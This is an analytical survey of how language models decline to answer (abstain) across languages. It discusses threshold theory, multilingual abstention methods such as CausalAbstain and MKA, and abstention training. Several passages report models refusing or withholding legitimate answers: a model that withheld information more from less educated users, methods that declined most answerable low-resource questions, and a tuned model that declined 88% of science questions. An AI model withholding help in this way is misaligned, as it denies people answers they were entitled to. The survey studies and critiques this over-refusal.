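In English the detector removes 14 false answers and 12 right ones, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. In Bengali the equally good detector removes 42 false answers and 6 right ones, or 7 to 1, and even the weaker detector's ratio is 3 to 1. The ratio is higher in Bengali because there are more false answers to remove.

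At a penalty of 1 point, the equally good detector raises the total score from 60 to 62 in English and from −20 to 16 in Bengali. With the weaker detector, the Bengali score is zero, the same as if the model had answered no questions. At a penalty of 3 points, the Bengali score is negative even with the better detector, so the operator would need a stricter threshold.

### When declining makes the remaining answers worse

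In the example, the detector always withholds a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can be false for one group even when it is true on average.

They give each answer a margin, which equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. At a threshold τ, the system gives right answers with margins of at least τ and wrong answers with margins of −τ or less, and declines everything in between. If *F*(*m*) is the share of margins below *m*, then

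accuracy among answers given = (1 − *F*(τ)) ÷ (*F*(−τ) + 1 − *F*(τ))

Jones and colleagues prove that, when the distribution of margins is symmetric and "left-log-concave", a stricter threshold always raises the accuracy of the remaining answers if the model's accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, and always lowers it otherwise. Left-log-concave means that the logarithm of *F* is concave up to the mean, which is true of bell curves.

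Suppose the English margins form a bell curve with 80% of its area above zero. If the model abstains whenever the margin is within one standard deviation of zero, accuracy on the questions it still answers rises from 80% to 93%. If the Bengali margins form a curve of the same width with only 40% of its area above zero, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%, because the most confident Bengali answers are the most likely to be wrong.

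Jones and colleagues tested classifiers on five datasets that contain misleading cues. In one, most people with blond hair are women, so a model may use gender to guess hair colour and do badly on blond men. Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets. Accuracy for the worst-scoring group fell on the hair-colour data, sometimes rose and sometimes fell on three others, and rose slowly on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On MultiNLI, declining half of all questions raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the worst group's error rate went from 1.5 times the other's to 5 times.

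They also compared each classifier with a reference that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them without regard to group. The reference withholds the same share of wrong answers in every group, and the same share of right ones, as the equally good detectors do in the worked example. The classifiers did substantially worse than the reference for the worst group, which suggests that an operator should expect results closer to the row with the weaker Bengali detector.

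A system can match the reference only under a demanding condition. Suppose both groups start with more than 50% accuracy, and compare how densely their answers cluster at zero confidence, where abstention begins. At every threshold, the worst group can do as well as under the reference only if

density in the other groups ÷ density in the worst group ≤ error rate in the other groups ÷ error rate in the worst group

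If a model gets 20% of its English answers and 40% of its Bengali answers wrong, the answers it gives with almost no confidence must be at least twice as common in Bengali. The wider the accuracy gap, the harder this condition is to meet. When Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the error of the worst group, the groups' accuracies moved closer together, and abstention then improved the worst group at roughly the reference rate. Developers may likewise need to narrow the accuracy gap between languages before abstention can serve the languages evenly.

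### How far this applies to languages

A language with low accuracy is not necessarily in the worst case. If accuracy falls at every stricter threshold, right answers must tend to have lower confidence than wrong ones, which means an AUROC of 0.5 or less. Datta and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of about 0.7 in Bengali, even though the models got most questions wrong. A threshold on those scores would usually raise accuracy among the remaining answers.

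The worst case is more likely for questions on which a model confidently prefers a particular false answer. When Wang and colleagues' model had learned conflicting versions of a fact in English and Turkmen, it repeated the English version. The models that Romanou and colleagues tested did worse than chance on about half of the hardest Ghanaian questions. Abstention might remove the hesitant guesses on such questions but leave the shared misconceptions.

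Jones and colleagues' systems also had no information about each example's group. A program can usually identify the language of a question, so an operator can set a separate threshold for each language.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on languages. It used 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to test decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The models had to choose which of 59 things the user wanted, and a 90% confidence threshold decided whether the system acted on the choice or passed the request to a person. OpenAI's model chose correctly for "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 98%, 52% and 30% respectively, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic response.

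All three models had lower coverage in each of the 50 other languages than in English. OpenAI's model acted on 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. When a model correctly understood a request in both English and another language, it acted on the English version more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. In every language, at most 8.2% of the accepted choices were wrong, so the disparity here was almost entirely in coverage.

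When Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language to allow 5% errors, English coverage was still 17.3 to 18.9 points above the average of the other languages. Translating the requests into English first reduced that lead to between 6.7 and 13.7 points. The requests were originally written in English, which might have favoured English, but the same pattern appeared with requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages. Classifying a request is easier than recalling a fact, so gaps on factual questions may differ in size.

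Equal coverage across languages is not a realistic goal while accuracy differs between them. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, a study of image classifiers, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is independent of the group. If scores are calibrated in each language, the average score in a language equals the accuracy there. Scores that were independent of language would have the same average in every language, so accuracy would have to be the same as well.

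### Fewer false answers or more help

The case for abstention is that a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. In the worked example, abstention could remove more false answers for Bengali speakers than for any other group.

The objection is that abstention also deprives the same people of help. Stanford University (2025) reports that language models work well for 1.52 billion English speakers, less well for 97 million Vietnamese speakers, and worse still for 1.5 million Nahuatl speakers. With strict thresholds, models would refuse the worst-served groups most often. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models gave less accurate answers to users described as less educated or less proficient in English, and that Claude withheld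 information more often from less educated users. The paper warns that both misinformation and refusals could deepen existing inequalities.

Jones and colleagues leave the fairness of unequal coverage as an open question. Much depends on what happens after a refusal. The threshold rule gives declining a score of 0, but a user who can easily find the answer elsewhere gets something from being told to look. If that is worth *u* points, the threshold becomes

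*t* = (*L* + *u*)/(1 + *L*)

With a penalty *L* of 3 points, the threshold is 75% when the user has nowhere else to look and 80% when looking elsewhere is worth 0.2 points. A Bengali speaker with few other sources should then get a more lenient threshold than an English speaker. But that person may also be less able to check the answer, so *L* may be higher, which calls for a stricter threshold. Accuracy figures alone aren't enough to choose the threshold, because the choice also depends on what users do when a model declines.

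The objection is strongest when the model has the knowledge but cannot retrieve it in the language of the question, because a system that abstains without first trying another language fails to give an answer it could have given.

Requiring the same error rate in every language can mean answering far fewer questions in some of them. To match the English error rate of 8.1% in the worked example while still giving 34 right answers, the Bengali detector would have to catch 57 of the 60 wrong answers. Coverage in Bengali would then be 37%, half the English figure.

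### What a fair test must report

To test whether abstention narrows a gap between languages, researchers need to count the right, wrong and declined answers to equivalent questions in each language. They also need a run in which the model must answer every question. They should report error rates both per question asked and per answer given, and compare languages by both the difference and the ratio of their error rates, because one can rise while the other falls.

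Coverage at a fixed error rate makes systems easier to compare, but small samples make it unreliable. In Yao and colleagues' tests, thresholds set to allow 5% errors led to a higher error rate on new requests about half of the time. Calibration error can't replace coverage as a measure because it can be similar across languages even when coverage differs widely. For OpenAI's model, calibration error in every language was within 1.8 points of the English figure, while coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English.

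Averages over languages can hide differences between them. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) compared 13 model variants and found that better overall performance doesn't necessarily mean greater fairness between languages. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) recommends that developers report performance separately for each language they support.

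Finally, a method should beat declining at random. Sahoo and colleagues point out that adding noise to a confidence score also makes coverage more equal, but causes more errors. On one of their datasets, an alternative score meant to treat groups more evenly did no better than added noise for one of the three models. In the worked example, declining 48 Bengali questions at random would leave about 31 false answers among the remaining 52, compared with 18 for the better detector.

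## Methods that decide whether to abstain without retraining the model

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, by Feng and colleagues, was the first study of abstention in several languages, according to *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025). Its method works at answering time and leaves the model's weights unchanged, despite the word "Teaching" in the title.

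### Feedback in three related languages

The model first answers the question. It then writes three one-paragraph reviews of whether its answer is correct, each in a different language related to the question's language. After reading the reviews, it judges the answer true or false, and the system abstains if the judgment is "false". This takes five requests to the model per question instead of one.

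Feng and colleagues expected reviews in related languages to bring out knowledge that the model misses in the original language. In one example, the model was asked in Chinese how scientists learn most about the structure of the Earth's core and mantle. It chose samples from deep drilling, but the right answer was seismic waves. Its Arabic review supported drilling, its Danish review favoured measurements of the magnetic field, and its Slovak review was a confused account of nuclear energy and gravity. The model then correctly rejected its answer, although no review had mentioned seismic waves. Disagreement between reviews can thus be useful even when all of them are wrong, but confused reviews could also make a correct answer look doubtful.

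To choose the languages, the researchers used Lang2vec, a database that describes each language with lists of numbers for six attributes, including syntax, geography, sounds and family. If *v*ₐ(ℓ) is the list for language ℓ and attribute *a*, the paper defines the distance between two languages as the average over the six attributes of

*v*ₐ(ℓ) · *v*ₐ(ℓ′) ÷ (‖*v*ₐ(ℓ)‖ × ‖*v*ₐ(ℓ′)‖)

and picks the three languages with the smallest distance. This expression is the cosine similarity, which is larger for languages that are more alike, so the printed rule would pick the least related languages. It is almost certainly a misprint. The languages listed for Bengali are Hindi, Telugu and Nepali, and when the researchers deliberately chose the most distant languages instead, results got worse. Some of the pairings are still odd, such as Chinese with Arabic, Slovak and Danish.

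### Results in seven South Asian languages

The two main tests were M-MMLU, a set of exam questions, and M-Hellaswag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. Both are multiple-choice tests machine-translated from English into 26 languages. Feng and colleagues used about 800 test questions per language. They classed eight of the languages as high-resource, including German, Chinese and Vietnamese, and seven as low-resource: Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada. They tested GPT-4, ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) and Aya-13B, an open model built for many languages.

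They compared their method with nine existing ones and varied the language of the reviews. The table shows some of the M-MMLU results, measured by abstain accuracy, which is the share of decisions to answer or decline that were right.

| Method | Aya-13B, high-resource | Aya-13B, low-resource | GPT-4, high-resource | GPT-4, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence | 61.3% | 48.6% | 43.2% | 48.7% |
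| Instruction tuning | 53.9% | 40.4% | 78.9% | 47.3% |
| Model judges its answer without reviews | 41.0% | 33.7% | 68.6% | 58.9% |
| Decide in English, apply to all languages | 45.0% | 39.0% | 76.4% | 62.1% |
| Reviews in the language of the question | 51.2% | 55.1% | 72.8% | 61.3% |
| Reviews in English | 61.1% | 59.9% | 78.9% | 61.7% |
| Reviews in three random languages | 54.0% | 58.3% | 69.8% | 63.1% |
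| Reviews in three related languages | 63.1% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

Reviews in related languages gave both models their best average in the low-resource languages, on both M-MMLU and M-Hellaswag. The paper reports an improvement of up to 9.2%, which is GPT-4's relative gain from 62.1% with the best existing method to 67.8%, or 5.7 percentage points. On M-Hellaswag, GPT-4 gained 1.6 points, from 57.6% to 59.2%.

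Several existing methods did much worse outside high-resource languages. When asked to state its confidence, Aya-13B gave meaningful scores in high-resource languages but repeated one number, such as 0.8, for almost every question in low-resource ones, which made any confidence cut-off useless for deciding when to abstain.

Instruction tuning, the only method that changes the model's weights, fell the most, by an average of 35.3% in relative terms. With GPT-4, it tied for the best score in high-resource languages and had the worst in low-resource ones. The paper leaves the details of the training to an earlier, English-only study and doesn't explain how GPT-4, whose weights are not public, was tuned, so these results are only tentative evidence that trained abstention transfers badly. The size of the fall also depends on how abstain accuracy is calculated.

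### Why a high abstain accuracy can be misleading

A system that never abstains has an abstain accuracy equal to the model's accuracy. If GPT-4 answered every question and was right on 78% in German and 50% in Bengali, its abstain accuracy would be 28 points lower in Bengali. A system that always abstains has an abstain accuracy equal to the model's error rate, so it scores 65% if the model would have been right 35% of the time.

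Let *a* be the share of questions that the model would get right if it had to answer all of them. With abstention, let *r* be the share of questions to which the system gives a right answer, and *w* the share to which it gives a wrong one. The wrong answers it withholds are then 1 − *a* − *w* of all questions, so

abstain accuracy = *r* + (1 − *a* − *w*) = (1 − *a*) + (*r* − *w*)

The first term, 1 − *a*, is the score for abstaining on every question. A method therefore beats that score only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones.

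An appendix to the paper reports *r* − *w*, under the name "effective reliability", for Aya-13B on M-MMLU. With reviews in related languages, it was +2.8 points in the high-resource languages and −2.9 points in the low-resource ones. Subtracting these values from the abstain accuracies gives the score for declining every question, which is 60.3% in the high-resource languages and 66.4% in the low-resource ones. The method scored 63.5% in the low-resource languages, which is lower than declining every question would have scored. In those languages, *r* − *w* was negative for all 12 methods in the appendix.

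The appendix also reports that, of the answers the system gave, 54.0% were right in high-resource languages and 44.7% in low-resource ones. Together with *r* − *w*, these percentages can be used to estimate what happened to every 100 questions. The last row shows the estimated result of declining the same number of questions at random. The figures are approximate because they come from averages over languages, and rounding leaves some rows a point short.

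| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined, would have been right | Declined, would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource, no abstention | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| High-resource, related-language reviews | 19 | 16 | 21 | 44 |
| Low-resource, no abstention | 34 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-resource, related-language reviews | 12 | 15 | 21 | 51 |
| Low-resource, declining at random | 9 | 18 | 24 | 48 |

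In the low-resource languages, the method cut wrong answers from 66 to about 15 per 100 questions, nearly all of it by declining 73% of the questions. Declining the same share at random would have cut wrong answers to 18. One metric that Wen and colleagues list, abstention precision, is the share of declined questions that the model would have answered wrongly. Here it was about 71%, compared with 66% for declining at random.

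The method withheld 77% of the wrong answers in these languages but also 63% of the right ones. Feng and colleagues found that it withheld right answers more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, which they call desirable because models should be more cautious where they know less. But with this much caution, a speaker of Tamil or Nepali would get a right answer to about one question in eight.

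The hallucination gap almost disappears when measured per question asked, with 15 wrong answers in low-resource languages and 16 in high-resource ones, but it widens when measured per answer given. The error rate per answer falls from 60% to 46% in high-resource languages and only from 66% to 55% in low-resource ones. A "hallucination" in these tests is a wrong choice among the given options, which is easier to count than false statements in free text but less like what users see.

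By the same calculation, the instruction-tuned Aya-13B answered about 83% of the questions in the low-resource languages and gave 54 wrong answers per 100 questions asked. It scored low there because it declined too few questions. Its published figures for high-resource languages are inconsistent. They imply that the model could answer only 32% of the questions, while most other methods' figures imply about 40%, so Aya-13B's figures can't show whether it declined more readily in those languages.

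The appendix doesn't give the figures needed to do this calculation for GPT-4. Its score of 67.8% in low-resource languages beats both always answering and always declining if its accuracy there was between 32.2% and 67.8%, which is plausible. In high-resource languages, GPT-4 could have matched its score of 78.5% by answering every question if it got 78.5% of them right. Some of the 10.7-point gap between the two groups probably comes from GPT-4 knowing fewer answers in the low-resource languages rather than from worse decisions about when to decline.

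Comparing methods at the same coverage avoids most of these problems, because a method can't improve its score by declining more questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods this way, using only questions for which every method produced a usable answer.

A third test, Belebele, which measures reading comprehension, supports the same conclusion. In low-resource languages, reviews in related languages had the highest abstain accuracy, 63.9%, while a cut-off on token probabilities scored 36.0%. If the cut-off let nearly every answer through, the model answered about 36% of the questions correctly, and declining them all would have scored about 64%.

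### Choosing the languages for the reviews

Feng and colleagues tested other ways of choosing the languages, using ChatGPT on M-MMLU. With the default choice, abstain accuracy in the low-resource languages was 44.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Choosing languages by their sounds raised it to 50.2%, and choosing them by cultural group, as defined by the World Values Survey, raised it to 53.2%. The researchers conclude that reviews from related cultures help most.

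A simpler explanation may be that ChatGPT writes better reviews in languages with more training text. The cultural grouping pairs each of Tamil, Marathi and Kannada with Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. Arabic and Hindi have more training text than the default choices for Tamil, which are Malayalam, Marathi and Kannada, all low-resource. Choosing languages by their sounds paired Tamil with Chinese, Italian and Dutch, which have little cultural connection to it, and that also beat the default. But the amount of training text can't be the only factor, since English reviews did worse than related-language reviews with both GPT-4 and Aya-13B.

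The researchers also report that the gaps in abstain accuracy between high- and low-resource languages were largest in subjects such as American and European history, and smallest in subjects such as physics and electrical engineering. This fits the contrast between factual knowledge and mathematics that Takase and Honda found in Japanese, so the gaps may reflect what the model knows in each language more than how well it decides to abstain.

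Using a different model for the reviews also helped in low-resource languages. When Aya-13B, a smaller multilingual model, reviewed GPT-4's answers, abstain accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.5% in those languages but fell from 78.5% to 76.0% in high-resource ones. An operator could therefore use Aya-13B as the reviewer only for questions in languages that GPT-4 handles badly.

The decisions are somewhat unstable. When the researchers generated new reviews three times, the model made the same decision all three times on 71% to 84% of M-MMLU questions, depending on the language. Aya-13B's abstain accuracy in low-resource languages also varied erratically with the number of reviews in random languages. It was 49.6% with two reviews, 58.3% with three and 50.0% with four. That drop of about eight points is larger than the lead of related-language reviews over English reviews (3.6 points) or over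 reviews in random languages (5.2 points), so the ranking of methods with similar scores is not very reliable.

### Decisions that differ between languages

If a model made the same decision in every language, an operator could translate each question into English and make the decision in English. To test whether decisions match, Feng and colleagues compared them on the same questions in groups of three languages. They measured how often the model abstained in at least two of the three. This rate was 74.5% for three related languages and 48.1% for three unrelated ones. It was 70.5% for three high-resource languages and 48.4% for three low-resource ones.

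This measure also rises when a model abstains more often, whether or not it abstains on the same questions. The appendix reports a stricter measure, the share of questions on which the model made the same decision in all three languages. By that measure, related languages agreed on 23.1% of questions, unrelated languages on 20.9%, high-resource languages on 32.1%, and low-resource languages on 16.2%. If each decision were a fair coin toss, all three would match 25% of the time, and only the high-resource languages agreed more often than that.

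Some disagreement is desirable, because a model that answers correctly in German and wrongly in Bengali should abstain only in Bengali. But agreement this low makes an English decision a poor substitute for one made in Bengali, which may be why the method that decided in English did worse in the low-resource languages than the one that used reviews in related languages.

### Equality measured by the Gini coefficient

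To measure how evenly a method serves different languages, Feng and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ ≤ … ≤ *u*ₙ are the abstain accuracies in *n* languages, from lowest to highest,

*G* = (1/*n*) × (*n* + 1 − 2 × Σᵢ (*n* + 1 − *i*)*u*ᵢ ÷ Σᵢ *u*ᵢ)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all languages have the same score. Two languages with scores of 40% and 60% have a coefficient of 0.10. In the main comparison, reviews in related languages had the lowest coefficient, 0.028, compared with 0.032 for token probabilities and 0.056 for English reviews. With ChatGPT, choosing languages by culture reduced the coefficient from 0.094 to 0.044.

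The coefficient can be low even when speakers of different languages get unequal help. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions in German and 30% in Bengali. If it answers every German question and declines every Bengali one, its abstain accuracy is 70% in both languages and the coefficient is 0, but Bengali speakers get no answers.

### CausalAbstain

A bad review can persuade a model to reject a correct answer or keep a wrong one. In *CausalAbstain*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to decide whether to count the reviews. The model first judges its answer true or false three times without reviews. It then writes three reviews in each of three languages and judges the answer again after each review, for nine more verdicts.

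The method converts each set of three verdicts into a probability that the answer is true. If *k* of the three are "true",

*p* = exp(*k*/3) ÷ (exp(*k*/3) + exp(1 − *k*/3))

which gives 27%, 42%, 58% or 73% for zero to three "true" verdicts. It then calculates two differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The direct effect is the difference between the verdicts without reviews and an even 50–50 split. The indirect effect for a language is the difference between the verdicts with and without reviews in that language. If the indirect effect is larger in at least one language, the majority of all nine verdicts with reviews decides. Otherwise the majority of the three without reviews does.

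In one example, a model answers 6 to a Chinese mathematics question whose correct answer is 11. The example uses a simpler version of the method, with all the reviews in Chinese. Without reviews, the verdicts are true, false and true, so *p* is 58% and the direct effect is 0.0034. With reviews, they are false, false and true, so *p* is 42% and the indirect effect is 0.0137. Because the indirect effect is larger, the system takes the reviews into account and correctly abstains.

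As printed, however, the comparison never changes the outcome. If the reviews in some language reverse the majority, *p* crosses 50%, so it changes by more than its original distance from 50%. The indirect effect is then always larger, and the method uses the reviews. The method ignores the reviews only if the majority in every language agrees with the verdicts made without them, and then both votes give the same result. CausalAbstain is therefore equivalent to a simple majority vote of the nine verdicts made after reviews.

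Sun and colleagues tested that simple vote separately, and it scored 0.6 to 2.3 points below the full method on average. But on M-Hellaswag the two scored the same in all four low-resource languages, with both Aya-13B and ChatGPT. The differences elsewhere may come from new random samples, replies that were neither "true" nor "false", or code that doesn't follow the printed rule.

Voting over more reviews seems to help. The table gives the average abstain accuracy in Bengali, Telugu, Nepali and Kannada. The last column shows the best of four older methods.

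| Model and test | Feng and colleagues' method | CausalAbstain | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-13B, M-MMLU | 56.1% | 56.1% | 52.4% |
| Aya-13B, M-Hellaswag | 55.6% | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| ChatGPT, M-MMLU | 47.1% | 55.5% | 59.6% |
| ChatGPT, M-Hellaswag | 50.3% | 53.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, M-MMLU | 66.0% | 68.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, M-Hellaswag | 69.2% | 71.6% | 58.9% |

CausalAbstain outperformed Feng and colleagues' method in five of the six comparisons and matched it in the other. With ChatGPT, however, asking the model for its confidence beat both methods. Asking for confidence also scored higher for ChatGPT in these four languages than in the better-resourced ones, as would be expected if it led the model to decline most questions. Sun and colleagues report only abstain accuracy, so the table doesn't show how many false answers any of the methods removed.

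The table also includes a rerun of part of the earlier study. Reviews in related languages originally gave Aya-13B an average of 62.2% on M-MMLU in these four languages, but gave 56.1% in the new test. That drop is as large as most of the gains that either paper reports.

On two newer models, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4, CausalAbstain had the highest average across all eight languages tested. In the four low-resource languages, it averaged 55% with Llama 3.2 and 49% with Phi-4, so Phi-4's decisions in those languages were no better than chance.

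With ChatGPT, reviews in English worked about as well as reviews in related languages on M-Hellaswag, scoring 58.8% and 58.3% averaged over the eight languages, while reviews in the language of the question scored 50.8%. With GPT-4o, English reviews scored lowest, at 72.3%, against 75.4% for related languages and 74.9% for the language of the question. The best language for reviews therefore depends on the model. The method needs no training, but it does need labelled questions. Sun and colleagues used 100 held-out questions to choose the related languages for each language.

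It also needs more requests per question than Feng and colleagues' method: ten compared with five, by Sun and colleagues' count. The procedure Sun and colleagues describe seems to need at least 13, made up of one answer, three verdicts without reviews and nine reviews with verdicts. A version with reviews only in the language of the question needs fewer.

### Agreement between answers in several languages

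Duwal (2025), in *MKA* (Multilingual Knowledge Abstention), compared the model's answers in different languages instead of using reviews. A program translates the question into six other languages, the model answers each version, and the program translates the answers back. The method then picks the answer whose sequences of letters are most similar to those of the others.

Its confidence depends on how close the other answers are in meaning to the chosen one. If *s*ᵢ is the similarity of answer *i* to the chosen answer, on a scale where 1 means the same, and there are *n* other answers,

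confidence = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) ÷ *n*

where the weight *w*ᵢ is 1.5 if *s*ᵢ is above 0.8 and 1 otherwise. The extra weight means that a few near-identical answers count for more than many loosely similar ones. The system abstains if the confidence is below a cut-off.

Unlike the review methods, this method can also replace a wrong answer with a right one, as voting across languages did in Diskind and colleagues' experiments. Its weak point is translation. In one example, the model correctly answered "cortex" to a question about the brain in all six languages, but the Spanish answer, *corteza*, was translated into English as "crust", its other meaning. "Crust" had a similarity of only 0.19 to the chosen answer, but enough of the other answers matched for the system to answer anyway.

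Duwal tested five open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 200 exam questions in each of six languages. The score, called effective accuracy, is abstain accuracy multiplied by coverage, so a system can't get a high score by declining nearly everything. Without the method, the models answer every question, so the score equals their accuracy. The table gives the best result in each language.

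| Language | Best without MKA | Best with MKA | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 24.5% | 42.0% | +71.2% |
| Indonesian | 43.5% | 52.8% | +21.4% |
| Swahili | 28.5% | 34.2% | +20.1% |
| English | 62.0% | 71.6% | +15.5% |
| Japanese | 51.5% | 45.5% | −11.6% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 29.4% | −24.6% |

The 71.2% improvement in Bengali compares Qwen2.5 7B without the method to Gemma 2 27B with it, and the second score gives credit for declining correctly, so the figure does not measure a rise in the share of correct answers. A model can earn a lot of this credit even by declining at random. Without the method, Gemma 2 27B had an accuracy of 15.5% in Bengali. Declining 39% of the questions at random would have raised its effective accuracy to 25.9%, a relative improvement of 67%.

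The starting scores in Bengali are also suspicious. The questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%, but all five models scored lower, and Gemma 2 2B scored only 5.5%. Duwal marked an answer as correct if a program rated its meaning as close enough to the reference answer, which probably rejected many correct Bengali answers. The gain of 17.5 points is larger than declining at random would explain, but it is unclear how much of it comes from better answers, better abstention or easier marking.

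The other gains are uncertain too. With 200 questions, a rise of 5.7 points, as in Swahili, could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours the method, because each result with it is the best of 15 combinations of model and language set, while each result without it is the best of five models.

Duwal attributes the loss in Yoruba to poor translation. On a scale where higher is better, the translation program scores 26.6 from Yoruba into English and 13.8 in the other direction, compared with 48.1 and 37.9 for Swahili. If this is right, the method is least useful for languages without good translation programs, which tend to be the ones with the least training text.

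### Newer models and false abstentions

The models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested newer ones, including Google's Gemma-4-31B and two versions of Qwen3, on mathematics problems, some of them unsolvable, in English, French and Greek. It used two prompts and none of the three methods above. With the standard prompt, most models rarely abstained, and even the Qwen3 models did so only about 25% of the time.

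A prompt that alerted the models to unsolvable problems sharply raised abstention in every model. Gemma-4-31B and the Qwen3 models then recognised unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. A model adapted to French and another adapted to Greek each abstained most in the language it was adapted to, on both solvable and unsolvable problems.

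The pattern resembles what Feng and colleagues found in low-resource languages, where their method withheld more of the correct answers. The comparison is limited because unsolvable problems, like false-premise questions, don't test for missing knowledge, and French and Greek have far more training text than Kannada or Yoruba. If only correct abstentions were counted, the newer multilingual models would have seemed equally good in all three languages, even though they withheld more answers in Greek that they could have given.

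## How models are trained to abstain

Abstention training changes a model's weights, either by giving the model examples of questions it should decline or by rewarding it for declining questions it would get wrong.

### Learning from examples

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of responses that developers have chosen. To train a model to abstain this way, developers first test it on questions with known answers, usually asking each question several times. They then pair each question the model got right at least once with the right answer, and every other question with "I don't know". In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers to each question before labelling it unknown.

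Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) described an early version of this recipe in *R-Tuning*. They had three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters answer each training question once. In their main version, every training example keeps the right answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if not. In a variant, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer. When later studies compare their methods with R-Tuning, they usually use this variant.

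On three sets of questions with absurd premises or invented concepts, the largest R-Tuned model refused to answer 96% to 98% of them, while the same model with ordinary fine-tuning refused 2% to 12%. None of these questions had an answer, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tested the replacement variant in *KARL*, training Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches. On new questions from the same collection, wrong answers fell from 55% to 18% of questions asked, but right answers also fell, from 39% to 25%. Declining as many questions at random would have left about 18% right and 25% wrong, so the model had learned to decline more often when it was likely to be wrong.

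That skill did not carry over to multiple-choice science questions. The model declined 88% of them, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 82% to 10%. When it did answer, it was right 84% of the time, hardly more than before training, so it was declining almost at random.

Wen and colleagues describe two ways to limit excessive caution: training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and training on pairs of responses. The pairs teach the model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, and to prefer a right answer to "I don't know". They can still make a model too cautious if they favour declining too often. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning can erode the habit of abstaining, so a developer who later adapts the model to Bengali would have to test abstention again.

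### Unfamiliar facts encourage guessing

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to invent answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S model. They asked the model each question 170 times and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size, all with correct answers but with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

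The model learned the unknown facts slowly. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on new questions was usually highest, it had learned few of them, and they had not reduced accuracy. After 50 passes, it had learned them all. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy on new questions fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. Even on facts that the original model had reliably produced, accuracy fell from 96% to 56%.

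Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a straight line:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *k* − 8.3 × *u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, *u* is the corresponding share of unknown facts, and accuracy is in percent. Learning unknown facts therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning known facts raised it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible reason, which is that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

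Stopping early, removing the unknown facts, or replacing their answers with "I don't know" each avoided most of the damage. When half of the training facts were unknown, the model trained with "I don't know" labels gave 36 right and 22 wrong answers per 100 test questions at the best stopping point, compared with 43 and 57 for the model trained on the right answers. After 50 passes, the models gave 34 and 21 compared with 39 and 61. Gekhman and colleagues cite other research in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions as they had been taught to respond to unfamiliar training examples. A model taught to answer those examples confidently will therefore guess when a question is unfamiliar.

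This suggests that translating English training data carries a risk. A model may know a fact in English but not in Bengali, so an example that is harmless in English could teach it to guess in Bengali. This is an inference, since Gekhman and colleagues tested one model in English. There is some evidence against a large effect. When von Rad and colleagues fine-tuned two models on right answers in 12 languages, accuracy on written answers mostly rose and hardly fell anywhere. However, their training questions were multiple-choice, so the models never had to produce an unfamiliar name.

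### Rewards for right, wrong and declined answers

In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own attempts instead of supplying a response to copy. The GRPO method that von Rad and colleagues adapted has the model attempt each question several times, often eight. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

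Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

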